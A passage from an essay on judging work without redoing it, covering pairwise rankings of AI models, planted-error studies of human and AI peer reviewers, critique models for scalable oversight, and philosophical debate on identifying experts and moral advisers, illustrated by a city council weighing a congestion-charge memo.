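A model that wins or ties 84.9 percent of comparisons with professionals must be fairly good if the professionals are. But the percentage doesn't show how bad its losing work is. Patwardhan and colleagues asked other experts to rate the work with which GPT-5 had lost. The experts rated about 29 percent of it as unfit for use, including about 3 percent that would have been catastrophic, for example because it gave a wrong diagnosis. They thought another 23 percent was better than the professional's version.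 Most of the remainder was usable but weaker. The researchers had to ask separately whether the work was fit for use because the ranking had left that out.

Some newer results leave out the professionals. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026) reports ratings from the company Artificial Analysis, whose version of the test compares models with each other. These are Elo ratings, as used in chess, which amount to the Bradley-Terry model on a different scale. Claude Fable 5 had 1,760 points and GPT-5.6 Sol had 1,748, so by the usual formula Fable 5 should win about 52 percent of their comparisons. A reader can't tell from these ratings whether either model does better than an accountant.

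Ranking and scoring can favor different models. In *Rubric Curriculum RL*, Claude Opus 4.5 preferred the trained model's stories to the original model's in 59.2 percent of comparisons on one benchmark, but gave them a slightly lower average score, 40.0 out of 100 against 40.8. Both scores were low, which the win rate alone doesn't show.

One remedy is to put something of known quality into the ranking. An exam board can mix in a few essays that barely passed last year, and pass whatever ranks above them. Somebody had to judge those essays first, but the board can reuse them many times. The council could likewise include "do nothing" as a candidate. If the charge ranks above doing nothing, it is worth adopting, at least when there are no other options. But deciding whether the charge is better than doing nothing is the judgment the council was hoping to avoid.

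### When appearance decides

A judge who compares two documents quickly may choose the one that looks better. In the *GDPval* results, models' success depended heavily on file type. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI says top AI models are reaching expert territory* (2025), Claude Opus 4.1 won 14 percent of comparisons on plain text, 46 percent on PDFs, and 48 percent on slides. Patwardhan and colleagues found that Claude was particularly good at layout, but cautioned that the plain-text tasks came from different kinds of work, so layout may not explain the whole difference.

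They also told GPT-5 to check its files more carefully for correctness and appearance. The black squares that had spoiled more than half of its PDFs disappeared, and its win rate rose by 5 percentage points. Some of that gain may have come from better content.

A client who commissions a set of slides is paying partly for layout, so experts who reward it aren't necessarily making a mistake. But layout has no bearing on whether a city should adopt a congestion charge. If polish leads a judge to prefer the worse recommendation more than half the time, her skill in the formula for the gap is negative, and the council would do better to choose at random. Formatting both memos the same way would remove differences in appearance, but differences in fluency could still sway her.

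### Preferences that run in a circle

With three memos, a reader's preferences may fail to produce an order at all. Suppose she compares three proposals on clean air, fairness and cost:

| | Clean air | Fairness | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memo A | Best | Middle | Worst |
| Memo B | Worst | Best | Middle |
| Memo C | Middle | Worst | Best |

If she prefers whichever memo does better on more criteria, she will choose B over A, A over C, and C over B. Three council members who each care about a different criterion would produce the same cycle by majority vote, even though each member ranks the memos consistently.

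One person's choices can form a circle. In 1969 the psychologist Amos Tversky offered students a series of gambles, each with a slightly smaller prize and a slightly better chance of winning than the one before. Some students chose the larger prize when comparing neighbouring gambles, since the chances looked almost the same, but chose the better chance when comparing the first gamble with the last. Tversky had selected these students because they seemed inclined to choose this way, and later researchers have argued that random variation explains much of such behaviour, so how common real circles are remains uncertain.

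The Bradley-Terry model cannot represent a circle, because it places everything on a single line. Given the reader's three choices, it would assign the memos equal quality, and anyone who saw only the result would think that she had found nothing to choose between them. (Whether two options can be neither better, worse nor equal is a separate question.)

She could avoid the circle by scoring each memo on each criterion, giving the criteria fixed weights and adding up the results, since totals always form an order. But then she would have to decide how much clean air counts against fairness and cost. Comparing two memos at a time didn't require her to fix any weights, which is why her judgments could form a circle.

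### Rival recommendations

Suppose the second memo advises against the charge. The council member can rank the quality of the work in the two memos by comparing their evidence and mistakes. This may be fairly quick, but the better memo can have the worse recommendation, as when a careful analyst gives too little weight to poorer drivers.

Ranking the recommendations, by contrast, requires her to decide whether the city should adopt the charge, because one recommendation is to adopt it and the other is not to. She can set aside the shared facts about the city only where they make no difference to the charge's effects, and she still has to weigh the air, the burden on drivers and the suburban traffic. She might instead ask which analyst is more trustworthy, but then she would be ranking the analysts rather than their arguments.

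If the memos had instead recommended a $6 charge and an $8 charge, she could find the better amount without deciding whether a charge was a good idea. So ranking avoids the full judgment only when the candidates agree on the part that is hardest to judge.

The opposing memo can still save her time on the search for omissions. Its author has every reason to mention the suburban traffic, which the first analyst missed, so she no longer has to think of it herself. If having both memos cut that search from 12 hours to 4, she would need 24 hours to read, check, search and weigh, compared with 27 for the first memo alone. She would still spend 10 of those hours weighing.

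## Finding a flaw without supplying a better judgment

An opposing memo saves the council member time because its author mentions the suburban traffic. But a reader can spot a flaw like this without writing a second memo or even having a view about the charge.

### Why flaws support rejection better than acceptance

A reader who finds an invalid step in a proof can reject the proof without reading further, but if she finds nothing wrong, she can't accept it with the same confidence, because she may have missed something.

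*RLAC* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses this logic to train language models. It counts a piece of writing as correct only if it meets every relevant criterion, so a biography with twenty correct facts and a wrong birth year fails. A critic therefore needs to find only one failure to reject the biography. One model writes, a second names the claim most likely to be wrong, and an outside program checks only that claim. Training a model to write eight-sentence biographies this way took about 77,000 checks, compared with 439,000 for a method that checked every fact, and the biographies were slightly more accurate.

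The memo differs from the biography in two ways. No outside program can confirm that the analyst has misjudged the burden on poorer drivers, and a recommendation does not have to satisfy every criterion, since a good policy can have real drawbacks. A flaw in the memo is fatal only if correcting it defeats the case for the charge.

Even a fatal flaw in the memo doesn't show that the charge is a bad idea, because a bad argument can have a true conclusion. A journal can reject a flawed paper and leave its question open. But if the council votes against the charge because the memo is flawed, it has chosen to let people keep driving into the centre for free, and nobody has shown that this is better. If the decision can wait, the council would do better to send the memo back for correction.

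### Three kinds of flaw

The memo could contain:

- **Local flaws.** A particular statement is wrong. For example, the analyst multiplies incorrectly, or reports a 15 percent fall in nitrogen dioxide when the study found 5 percent.
- **Omissions.** The analyst leaves out something that matters, such as the traffic that will move to the suburbs.
- **Disputed weights.** The analyst gives too little weight to poorer drivers.

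These flaws get harder to identify as the list goes on. A reader can find a local flaw by checking a statement in the memo against arithmetic or the cited study. To notice an omission, she has to know enough about traffic to think of what is missing. Once she has, anyone can confirm the omission by searching the memo for any mention of the suburbs.

A reader can often see the weights an analyst used, but can't call one wrong without at least a rough idea of what it should be. If the analyst had given no weight to poorer drivers' losses, people who disagree about the right weight could all reject that choice. If the weight is only somewhat low, a critic has to do much more weighing before she can object. She then supplies part of a rival judgment, even if she never says whether the city should adopt the charge.

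Deciding whether a flaw is fatal is a separate task from finding it, and it can be hard even when the flaw is an arithmetic error. The analyst's forecast of a fifth fewer vehicles implies revenue of $60 million a year, not the $75 million in the memo, but the analyst recommends the charge for the sake of cleaner air. If the scheme costs $20 million a year to run (another invented figure), it still pays for itself and the recommendation still stands. If it costs $70 million, the city will lose $10 million a year instead of gaining $5 million. The council would then be back to making the overall judgment, because it would have to decide whether cleaner air is worth the loss as well as the burden on poorer drivers.

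A critic can point out in a sentence that charging drivers to enter the city centre would push traffic into the suburbs. To know whether that flaw is fatal, somebody has to estimate how many drivers will go around the centre and weigh the dirtier air in the suburbs against the cleaner air in the centre. Other flaws are fatal however the benefits and harms are weighed. For example, the council can reject the recommendation if the law doesn't allow the city to charge drivers.

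An error in a published study often leaves its conclusions unchanged. *Errata for trial publications are not uncommon* examined 38 errors that medical journals had corrected in reports of clinical trials. Only 6 affected a study's conclusions. Another 20 affected the analysis of some outcome but not the conclusions, and 12 were trivial. Journals may retract a paper with a worse error instead of correcting it, so errors that affect conclusions could be more common than they were in this sample.

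### How many flaws reviewers miss

Researchers can measure how many flaws readers miss by planting some. In a 1998 study, Godlee, Gale and Martyn added eight weaknesses to a paper accepted by a medical journal and sent it to 420 of the journal's reviewers. The 221 who returned reports commented on two of the eight on average. According to *The Peer Review Process*, none found more than five.

The experiment also tested whether reviewers did better if they had to sign their reports or did not know who had written the paper. Neither made a significant difference to how many weaknesses they found. But the odds of recommending rejection were about half as high for reviewers who did not know the authors' identities. The estimate is imprecise, but it suggests that reviewers' verdicts depended on more than the flaws they listed.

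In *What errors do peer reviewers detect*, Schroter, Black and colleagues (2008) sent three papers to 607 reviewers for the medical journal *BMJ*. Each paper contained nine major planted errors and five minor ones. On average, reviewers found 2.58 of the major errors in the first paper, 2.71 in the second and 3.0 in the third, missing about two thirds each time. Short training courses made little difference.

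These counts may understate what the reviewers noticed, because a reviewer who has found enough to reject a paper has little reason to list its other errors. But this can't explain the results for reviewers who did not reject the papers, and they found fewer errors. For example, more than 60 percent of the reviewers who rejected a paper identified the most commonly detected error, a biased method of randomly assigning patients to treatments, compared with less than 40 percent of those who did not. Finding the error may have led reviewers to reject the paper, or those who already disliked the paper may have looked harder.

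Reviewers can also miss a gap between the evidence and the conclusion. *Perceptions of Conflict of Interest Disclosures among Peer Reviewers* cites an experiment with a fictitious manuscript in which 68 percent of reviewers did not realise that the results failed to support the conclusions.

With detection rates like these, a clean report is weak evidence. Suppose half of all memos contain a fatal flaw, and a reader catches it 30 percent of the time, about the rate at which the *BMJ* reviewers found major errors. Suppose also that she never mistakes a sound memo for a flawed one. Out of 100 memos, she will reject 15 and find nothing wrong with the other 85, of which 50 are sound. Finding nothing should therefore raise her confidence in a memo only from 50 percent to 59. If she caught 90 percent of fatal flaws, it would rise to 91. (Her rate would probably be lower for a strong author, whose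 mistakes are harder to spot.)

More readers help if they miss different things, but some flaws are hard for everyone to find. If three readers each catch 30 percent of flaws and their misses are unrelated, together they would raise confidence to 74 percent.

### What AI reviewers find

Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave the papers to language models and two commercial reviewing tools. The best system, GPT-5.5, caught 71 errors, and all the systems together caught 93. The seven they all missed were omissions. In one paper, Litvak had deleted the statement that all measures had been reported, along with the text about preregistration. A careful reviewer would have asked whether the researchers had measured other things and reported only the results they liked. Litvak's first set of errors had been too easy for the models,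 so he had to delete text as well as insert mistakes to make the test hard enough.

Finding a flaw in one passage can require evidence from elsewhere. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) planted 357 errors in 30 recent papers on astrophysics and machine learning. On the astrophysics papers, the coding agent Claude Code caught 91 percent of the numerical errors when given detailed instructions, because it could write and run programs to test the figures. Misrepresented citations were much harder to catch. Skepthical, a system that always retrieves the cited papers, caught 47 percent of these errors, and no other system caught more than 27 percent. Skepthical did not have this advantage on the machine-learning papers, apparently because the models already knew that literature better.

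Zubeldia and colleagues also found that almost every system did better on blatant errors than on subtle ones, but a subtle error can still invalidate a paper. In *FLAWS*, Xi, Rao and colleagues (2025) used language models to insert errors that would invalidate a key claim in a machine-learning paper, and discarded those that were too easy to find. They then asked five models to identify the passage containing the error. GPT-5, the best of them, found it in 19 percent of cases with three guesses and 39 percent with ten. These models are older than the ones Litvak tested, and the errors were different, so comparing the two sets of results doesn't show how much models have improved.

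Experiments of this kind reveal little about disputed weights, because a researcher would need to know which weights are right in order to plant a wrong one. Zubeldia and colleagues restricted their test to objective errors in identifiable places and left out questions such as how significant or novel a paper is, because these are harder to quantify. A system that does well on such tests might still be poor at noticing that a memo gives too little weight to fairness.

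### Telling that something is wrong and saying what

People can often tell that something is wrong before they can say what it is. Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, separated three abilities that a language model might have:

- generating an answer
- discriminating, which means telling whether an answer has flaws
- critiquing, which means putting a flaw into words

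They expected discriminating to be easier than critiquing. Most people can tell a cat from a dog, for example, but would struggle to explain why a photo of a cat does not show a dog. Critiquing may be easier or harder than generating. It is easier to criticise a bad story plot than to write a good story, but someone who smiles well in photos may be unable to explain why another person's smile looks false.

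To compare these abilities, Saunders and colleagues had a model write two summaries and tried two ways of choosing between them. One used the model's estimate of whether each summary had flaws. The other used the model's critiques, after people had judged whether each was valid and how serious the flaw was. The estimates led to better choices than the critiques did, which suggests that the model could detect problems its critiques didn't describe. This gap did not clearly shrink in larger models. On addition and reading comprehension, critiques did better than the estimates, probably because a program confirmed each critique using the right answers.

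Even so, the critiques helped people find flaws. Some summaries contained a flaw that a person had planted to mislead readers. People who saw the model's critiques found the flaw 45 percent of the time, compared with 27 percent for people working alone, and did not take noticeably longer.

McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues did similar research on code in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024). They trained a model, CriticGPT, to point out bugs and compared it with paid contractors. The contractors had a median of five years' experience with Python and spent around 50 minutes on each review. Raters preferred the model's critiques to the contractors' in 63 percent of cases on code with naturally occurring bugs. The model also caught more bugs, partly because the contractors wrote fewer comments.

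However, the model invented bugs and complained about trivial matters much more often than the contractors did. Lengthening a critique made it more likely to mention a given bug and also more likely to include a false or petty complaint. Contractors who edited the model's critique caught about as many bugs as the model alone and invented fewer. The editing matters because a long list of possible flaws is only useful if somebody can tell which ones are real.

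### Verifying a critique

Some critiques take only seconds to verify. If a critic says the memo's sum is wrong, the council member can redo it, and if the critic says the memo leaves out the suburbs, she can search the memo for them. She doesn't have to trust the critic, and she saves the hours it might have taken her to think of the suburbs herself.

The criticism "This gives too little weight to poorer drivers" is different, because to verify it she has to work out how much weight they deserve, which is what she hoped the critic would help her do. The analyst can reply that the critic gives too little weight to people who breathe the air in the centre, and she has no quicker way to verify that.

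Verifying critiques can take a lot of effort in total, even when each one is quite easy to verify. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026), 45 scientists rated 2,960 criticisms of 82 papers from *Nature* and related journals. The journals' reviewers wrote some of the criticisms and AI models wrote the others. This took the scientists 469 hours, or about seven minutes per rating and more than four hours each time a scientist went through the criticisms of a paper.

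They rated 86 percent of GPT-5.2's criticisms as correct, compared with 92 percent for the best human reviewer of each paper. But among the correct criticisms, they considered GPT-5.2's more significant on average. About a quarter of the AI models' criticisms had no counterpart in the human reviews, and most of these were also correct. A second AI reviewer adds less than a second human, because the AI reviewers' criticisms overlapped about six times as much as the humans' did.

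For 908 of the criticisms, Kim and colleagues obtained ratings from two scientists. The two agreed 86 percent of the time on whether a criticism was correct, but only 60 percent of the time on whether it was significant, marginal or not significant. This gap is weaker evidence than it looks that people can verify that a flaw exists more reliably than they can judge how much it matters. Most of the criticisms were correct, so two scientists who nearly always answered "correct" would agree often without much discernment, and the question about significance had three possible answers instead of two. One statistic that corrects for chance gives 0.82 for correctness and 0.44 for significance, but another, Cohen's kappa, gives 0.28 and 0.31.

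McAleese and colleagues found that raters agreed more about which critique was better when they had a description of a known bug in the code. With the description, a rater only has to check whether each critique mentions the bug. Without it, a rater may not be able to distinguish a true critique from a persuasive false one. Saunders and colleagues acknowledge this problem too, so they had the writers of misleading summaries record the flaws they had planted.

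McAleese and colleagues also ran CriticGPT on answers that a first rater had called flawless. When it reported a problem, second raters who saw the critique agreed 24 percent of the time that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. Without critiques, second raters marked down such answers 6 percent of the time. CriticGPT probably found real mistakes that the first raters had missed. But the 24 percent figure covers only answers in which it reported a problem, and some raters may have accepted a critique because it sounded right.

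### When the exchange ends

If a critique is hard to verify, someone can critique the critique. *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing* (2025) tested whether the task gets easier at each stage. On mathematics questions from China's university entrance exam, people were right 66 percent of the time when answering the questions, 83 percent when critiquing answers, and 91 percent when critiquing critiques. Some of the improvement came from extra work, since people at later stages could use what others had already done. When the researchers used majority votes to make the effort at each stage comparable, the figures were 82, 87 and 91 percent.

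The later stages saved little time. On an English exam, answering took about 18 minutes on average, and critiquing critiques took about 16. The questions on both exams also had right answers, so a critic could often point to a definite mistake in the previous person's reasoning.

Saunders and colleagues describe such exchanges with an analogy from complexity theory, which earlier researchers had used for debates between AI systems. A person judges a critique of an answer, or a critique of that critique, until she reaches a claim that she can recognise as true or false. If a critic says that a program fails when its input is empty, she can settle the matter by running it with an empty input. This works only if the last claim is easier to judge than the original answer, and Saunders and colleagues doubt that it always is. The question of how to solve climate change, for example, may lead to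 complex economic questions, which may in turn depend on predictions about the effects of climate change. They also suggest that where people's preferences differ, every answer may be open to criticism.

The exchange about the memo can end in a similar way if the critic and the analyst reach a claim the council can check. Suppose the critic says the charge would take too much from poorer drivers, and the analyst replies that few of them drive into the centre on weekdays. The council could settle that with a survey. The exchange can also end without agreement on the weights if the charge comes out ahead under both the critic's and the analyst's.

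But if the survey shows that many poorer drivers would pay, and the recommendation depends on the weights, more rounds may only produce new reasons to weigh. The critic can mention night-shift cleaners who have no bus home, and the analyst can mention children with asthma who live beside the main road. Both are relevant, and hearing about them may improve the council member's judgment, but she still has to decide how much each counts, unless she lets the critic or the analyst decide for her.

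## Assessing the person who judged instead of the judgment

If the council member lets the analyst settle the weights, she has no weighing left to do and accepts the recommendation because of who made it. Suppose she knows the analyst has been right on 80 percent of such questions. After reading only the last line of the memo, she can then be 80 percent confident that the city should adopt the charge, whereas doing everything the argument requires would take her 27 hours.

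Assessing the analyst by their record is a real way around premise 2, which says she has to weigh everything that bears on the charge. The record is evidence about whether the recommendation is right, even though it has nothing to do with air or traffic. But she has to find out what the record is, and if that takes the analyst's own skills, she has gained little.

### Plato's doctor

In Plato's *Charmides* (trans. W. R. M. Lamb, 1927), Socrates asks whether somebody without medical knowledge could tell a real doctor from a pretender. His companion Critias has suggested that temperance is a knowledge of what one knows and does not know. Socrates replies that someone with only this general knowledge might be able to tell that a man knows something, but not that he knows medicine. To test him, she would have to ask whether his statements about health and disease are true and his treatments right,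 and only another doctor could judge the answers. In general, Socrates says, people can recognise only a "fellow-artist", meaning someone who practises their own craft.

If Socrates is right, assessing the analyst takes the same competence as assessing the memo. But he overlooks that patients can tell when their fever has gone without studying medicine. One recovery is weak evidence because people often get better anyway, but a doctor whose patients regularly recover faster than untreated people probably knows some medicine.

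### Goldman's five kinds of evidence

Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, takes up Plato's question for a novice who hears two experts disagree and has no time to become an expert herself. Suppose a rival analyst has advised the council against the charge. Goldman's list suggests five things that a council member could look at:

- the arguments that each analyst gives, including their criticisms of each other
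- whether other experts agree with one of them
- how people qualified to judge experts rate them, which includes their degrees and professional accreditation
- signs of bias, such as a contract with the company that would run the cameras
- their track records

She can use the arguments in two ways. One is to follow them, which means becoming justified in believing the premises and in thinking that they support the conclusion. Goldman calls this direct justification and thinks a novice can rarely manage it, because many of the premises are "esoteric", or impossible for people outside the field to assess. The other is to look for signs of expertise in how each analyst argues. If one answers every point the other makes, and the other never has an answer, the first probably knows more. She can infer this without being able to tell whether the answers are good. Goldman also mentions quick and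 smooth replies, but trusts these less, since a skilled debater can produce them without knowing much.

Agreement among experts, like a reader's agreement with the analyst, is worth less if they are not independent, and it can be worth nothing. Suppose the analyst's recommendation has made the council member 80 percent confident in the charge, and a second expert then recommends it too. But this expert is a former student who repeats the analyst's view 90 percent of the time, whether it is right or wrong. The student's agreement is then no more likely if the charge is a good idea than if it is a bad one, so her confidence should stay at 80. Goldman's condition for a second expert Y to add anything to a first expert X, where H is the claim they both believe, is

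P(Y believes H, given that X does and H is true) > P(Y believes H, given that X does and H is false).

Y can meet this condition without ignoring X. A student who listens to the analyst's reasons and looks hard for objections has some chance of catching a mistake, so if the objections fail, the student's agreement adds something.

On bias, Goldman cites a study of published reports on new cancer drugs. Of the studies that nonprofit organisations had sponsored, 38 percent reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5 percent of those that drug companies had sponsored. (Some of the difference could be due to companies sponsoring studies of their more promising drugs.)

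Goldman thinks that track records may be the novice's best evidence. He argues that she can check them even if she can't answer the field's questions herself, because a statement can be esoteric at one time and easy to assess later. Few people can work out whether there will be an eclipse over Santa Fe on April 22, 2130, but anyone who is there on the day will be able to see. Similarly, a car owner may not know what is wrong with the engine, but she can tell whether it starts after the mechanic has finished. Once a novice has identified some experts this way, she can give some credit to the people they have trained and the colleagues they recommend.

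Luck rarely explains successes of this kind, because the expert often has to choose from a huge number of answers, such as the tens of thousands of medicines that a doctor might prescribe. In the council's case, however, "Adopt the charge" is one of only two answers, so somebody tossing a coin would get five such recommendations in a row right about 3 percent of the time. Correctly guessing how far traffic will fall after each of five schemes, to within a percentage point, would be much harder.

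### Levy's objection

Levy (2024), in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, accepts that people use these kinds of evidence and that they are the right kinds to look for. But he argues that using them well would require novices to make the judgments Goldman hoped to spare them.

In a debate, a well-prepared speaker hired by an industry may outperform a real scientist, and a listener needs to know the science to tell a good rebuttal from one that only sounds good. Agreement among scientists is also hard for a novice to assess. People who deny climate change accuse climate scientists of groupthink, so the novice has to ask whether the scientists' opinions are independent enough. But scientists rightly depend on each other. A biologist, for example, accepts the theory of evolution partly on trust, and only someone who knows the field can tell when such dependence is excessive.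 Bias is hard to judge too, because each side accuses the other of being motivated by money.

Even track records are open to dispute. During the COVID pandemic, experts disagreed about whether lockdowns did more harm than good, partly because nobody was sure how an economic slowdown affects health. Levy points out that they still disagree about the health effects of the 2008 recession. Researchers have attributed at least 10,000 extra suicides and more than 250,000 extra cancer deaths to it, yet there is also evidence that the overall death rate tends to fall in a recession. Deaths are among the easiest outcomes to measure, so if experts can't agree on how a recession affects them, a novice has little hope of grading the experts' past predictions.

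Philosophers call it "epistemic trespassing" when an expert settles a question in someone else's field by assessing the evidence herself. Such verdicts are usually unreliable, and Levy sees no reason why a novice's should be better. In his view, people use Goldman's evidence to extend trust they already have. They trust the graduates of institutions they trust, whether those are the well-known universities or others. Checking credentials more carefully will therefore not lead someone who starts by trusting the wrong sources to better ones.

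Levy's argument works best for long-running public controversies. As he explains, when a track record is easy to read, people have usually used it to settle the dispute already. So he has not shown that a council would struggle to find out which of two consultants made the better traffic forecasts for its last three schemes. He also concedes that choosing between two experts' answers arguably takes less expertise than working out an answer from scratch, because the person choosing can build on what the experts agree on. That is some reason to expect an asymmetry even when the novice has to consider the issue itself.

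In another paper, *Experts*, Grundmann is more hopeful about laypeople. They can recognise scientists as at least minimally competent, because science selects its members through training, competition and criticism, and they can then side with the view most of them hold. They should stop if they learn that a science has broken its own standards, as Soviet biology did under Lysenko. Levy could answer that this only extends a trust in science that the layperson already has. But that trust may well be justified, and it would help the council member with the question of how traffic affects nitrogen dioxide, which scientists study. No scientific community, however, has a settled view on how much clean air should count against the burden on poorer drivers.

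### Cognitive islands

Nguyen's *Cognitive Islands and Runaway Echo Chambers* explains why experts are much easier to identify in some fields than in others. Good mechanics are easy to identify because their customers can tell whether the car runs. Aeronautical engineers are only a little harder. Most people couldn't follow their calculations, but planes rarely crash, so it makes sense to trust the profession and therefore the licences it gives its members. Particle physicists produce little that an outsider can assess, but nuclear engineers rely on their results, and anyone can tell that nuclear reactors work.

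Nguyen borrows an idea from the philosopher Philip Kitcher, who described how scientists decide how much authority to give each other. In direct calibration, a scientist compares a colleague's opinions with her own. In indirect calibration, she relies on the opinions of other scientists whom she has already calibrated directly. Both methods start from her own opinions about the subject, which is why Goldman thinks novices can't use them. Nguyen applies indirect calibration to whole fields, and a novice can use this version because she can start from a working reactor instead of an opinion about physics.

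A cognitive island is a field that has no test whose results an outsider can read, and no link to another field that has one. Nguyen's likeliest examples are morality and the arts. A person with bad values, for instance, would not recognise a wise moral adviser's advice as good. Nguyen doesn't try to prove that these fields are islands, and he allows for intermediate cases. High finance before the mortgage crash was so hard for outsiders to check that it may have functioned like an island for a while.

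The congestion-charge memo is partly on an island and partly not. The council can compare the analyst's old traffic forecasts with the traffic. It can even learn something about omissions, because if an earlier scheme caused problems that the analyst's memo had not mentioned, residents will have noticed them. That would be valuable, since the search for omissions takes 12 of the reader's 27 hours and a good record could justify a much shorter one. (The record would have gaps, because nobody finds out what a memo overlooked about a scheme the council rejected.)

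But no later event would show that the analyst had given clean air the right weight. Even if most residents came to like an earlier scheme, it might still have placed too heavy a burden on the poorer ones. And a good forecasting record is weak evidence that the analyst chose the right weights, because someone can be excellent at predicting traffic and indifferent to fairness.

### Whether anyone can use a moral expert

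Michael Cholbi argued in 2007 that moral experts are of no use to the people who need them. He defines a moral expert as someone who very reliably gives correct moral advice, and he grants that such people may exist and recognise each other. But a non-expert can't tell whether their advice is correct, and she would need moral expertise to tell whether their reasons are good. An expert could recognise them but doesn't need their advice. Cholbi calls this the credentials problem. Nguyen adds that the argument also depends on morality having no link to a field with a readable test, and that it would then apply to every cognitive island.

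Nguyen's reply is that most people are neither novices nor complete experts. He is a trained musician himself and asks other musicians for advice all the time. He also describes several moral cases, including these:

- A teacher has to decide at once whether to report a student for plagiarism. Her friend Samantha nearly always reaches the same conclusions as she does, but in moments instead of a month, so she follows Samantha's advice.
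- A man knows that he is a poor judge of what is racially insensitive. His friend Jed has good moral judgment in the areas where he can assess it, so he trusts Jed about a Halloween costume, although he can't see the problem himself.

A council member could be in the man's position. At $6 a day for 250 days, the charge would cost a driver $1,500 a year. If the council member has never been short of money, she may know that she tends to underestimate what this means to someone who is. She could then defer to a colleague whose judgment she has found sound on other matters. This works only if people with good judgment in one part of morality tend to have good judgment in another, which Nguyen thinks is plausible.

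His reply does not solve Cholbi's problem for the complete novice. Few people think of themselves as complete novices about right and wrong, but many would say they are complete novices about macroeconomics. If macroeconomics were an island, they would have no way to choose an economist.

### Grading others by agreement with oneself

The council member judged her colleague sound because they had agreed about other things. This runs into what Nguyen calls the agreement problem. If she measures other people's expertise by how often they agree with her, she can never find anyone more expert than herself, because every disagreement will count against the other person.

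Suppose she is right about 80 of every 100 yes-or-no questions and grades three advisers in this way:

| Adviser | Questions the adviser gets right | Questions on which they agree with her |
|---|---|---|
| Never wrong | 100 | 80 |
| As good as she is, with unrelated mistakes | 80 | 68 |
| Makes exactly the same mistakes as she does | 80 | 100 |

The adviser who shares all her mistakes looks perfect to her, and the one who never makes any looks worse.

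Nguyen answers that she can also consider how they came to agree. In a case he calls Challenger, a student's academic adviser, Scott, keeps raising new arguments against the student's considered opinions. After thinking about them, the student usually recognises that they are better than his own reasons and changes his mind. The two end up agreeing, but the better arguments keep coming from Scott, which gives the student a reason to think that Scott knows more than he does. In a similar case, a friend named Xiu points out details in works of art that the narrator had missed, and he can then see for himself that they matter.

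Challenger shows that a person may recognise a better argument that he could not have produced. This weakens the claim that a reader needs the same competence as the author. The student has to be able to weigh Scott's arguments once he hears them, but he doesn't need to be able to think of them. Challenger also supports the suggestion that a council member might recognise a good weighting much faster than she could work one out.

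However, the student may be wrong about which arguments are better. If Scott were merely eloquent and leading him astray, the student would still hear new arguments, find them convincing and look back on his old opinion as naive. He could check a mechanic's work by trying to start the car, but on a cognitive island he has only his own judgment to go on, and Scott has been influencing it.

Judging the person saves little time at first, because the student has to think through each of Scott's arguments before he has grounds for trusting Scott. It saves more time later. If the council member had worked through several of the analyst's memos in full, at 27 hours each, and had repeatedly found the analyst's weighing better than her own, she might reasonably spend only the two hours it takes to read the next one.

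### No eye exam for moral judgment

A council member may have good reason to trust an adviser whom her colleagues have no reason to trust. In *Skepticism about Moral Expertise as a Puzzle for Moral Realism* (2011), Sarah McGrath considers why people doubt that there are moral experts if, as moral realists believe, there are moral facts. She observes that there is no independent check on moral judgment. In a passage that Nguyen quotes, she writes that "we possess no analogue to an eye exam". Two people who disagree about what is on a distant sign can have their eyes tested, and both can accept the result.

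Cholbi asked whether one person could find a moral expert for her own use. McGrath asks for a method that people who disagree could all accept, which is harder to find. Council members who care most about clean air will tend to find one adviser wise, and those who care most about poorer drivers will tend to prefer another, so appointing an expert to settle the weights would only move their disagreement to the choice of expert. Nguyen thinks nothing can solve this problem on a cognitive island where people disagree substantially. Believing in moral expertise does not solve it either. *An Empirical Perspective on Moral Expertise* surveyed 4,087 philosophers in 96 countries and found that the vast majority believe in it but differ about what it is.

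An individual who chooses her own advisers faces another danger, which Nguyen calls a runaway echo chamber. Suppose a council member gives no weight to what poorer drivers would lose. Even if she looks carefully and honestly for advisers with good judgment, the people who seem to her to have it are those who also ignore these losses. They agree with her about the charge, and she becomes more confident. But she chose them for sharing her weights, so they would have agreed with her whether or not those weights were right. Their agreement therefore fails Goldman's condition and should not have made her more confident.

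Nguyen considers whether people could escape by listening to everyone instead of choosing whom to trust. In Bert Baumgaertner's computer simulations, this led to true beliefs only when he assumed that more confident people were also more likely to be right. Without that assumption, the most entrenched beliefs spread, whether or not they were true.

### Deferring without understanding

Suppose the council member somehow does know that the analyst's moral judgment is reliable. Some philosophers think it would still be a mistake to adopt the analyst's view of what is fair just because the analyst holds it. Most people seem to find it normal to believe a mechanic who says the engine needs a new belt, but odd to believe that euthanasia is wrong only because somebody said so. Andow (2020), in *Why don't we trust Moral Testimony?*, confirmed in an empirical study that people think differently about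 moral and descriptive testimony.

In an influential explanation, *Moral Testimony and Moral Epistemology* (2009), Alison Hills argues that people have strong reasons to make up their own minds about moral questions, because they should aim at moral understanding as well as true beliefs. She takes moral understanding to be a set of abilities, including giving and following moral explanations and drawing moral conclusions for oneself. A person who takes somebody's word that a policy is unfair may come to know that it is, but she doesn't acquire these abilities. Sliwa (2017), in *Moral Understanding as Knowing Right from Wrong*, considers this account too narrow and argues that moral understanding is the ability to know right from wrong.

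Whoever is right about the term, a council member who knows only that the analyst favours the charge lacks the abilities that Hills describes. She can't explain to a night-shift cleaner why he should pay it, or tell whether the recommendation still holds if the scheme turns out to cost $70 million a year to run instead of $20 million. She would have to go back to the analyst each time the facts changed.

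This shows that understanding is worth having, but not that she should ignore reliable advice. A blog post, *testimony and moral understanding* (2013), makes this point against Hills. It grants that testimony provides knowledge at best, but argues that relying on it may be less than ideal without being in any way bad. Howell (2014), in *Google Morals, Virtue, and the Asymmetry of Deference*, similarly allows that it could be better to reach a moral truth without deferring, and yet right to defer in almost every case if the alternative is a serious risk of doing wrong.

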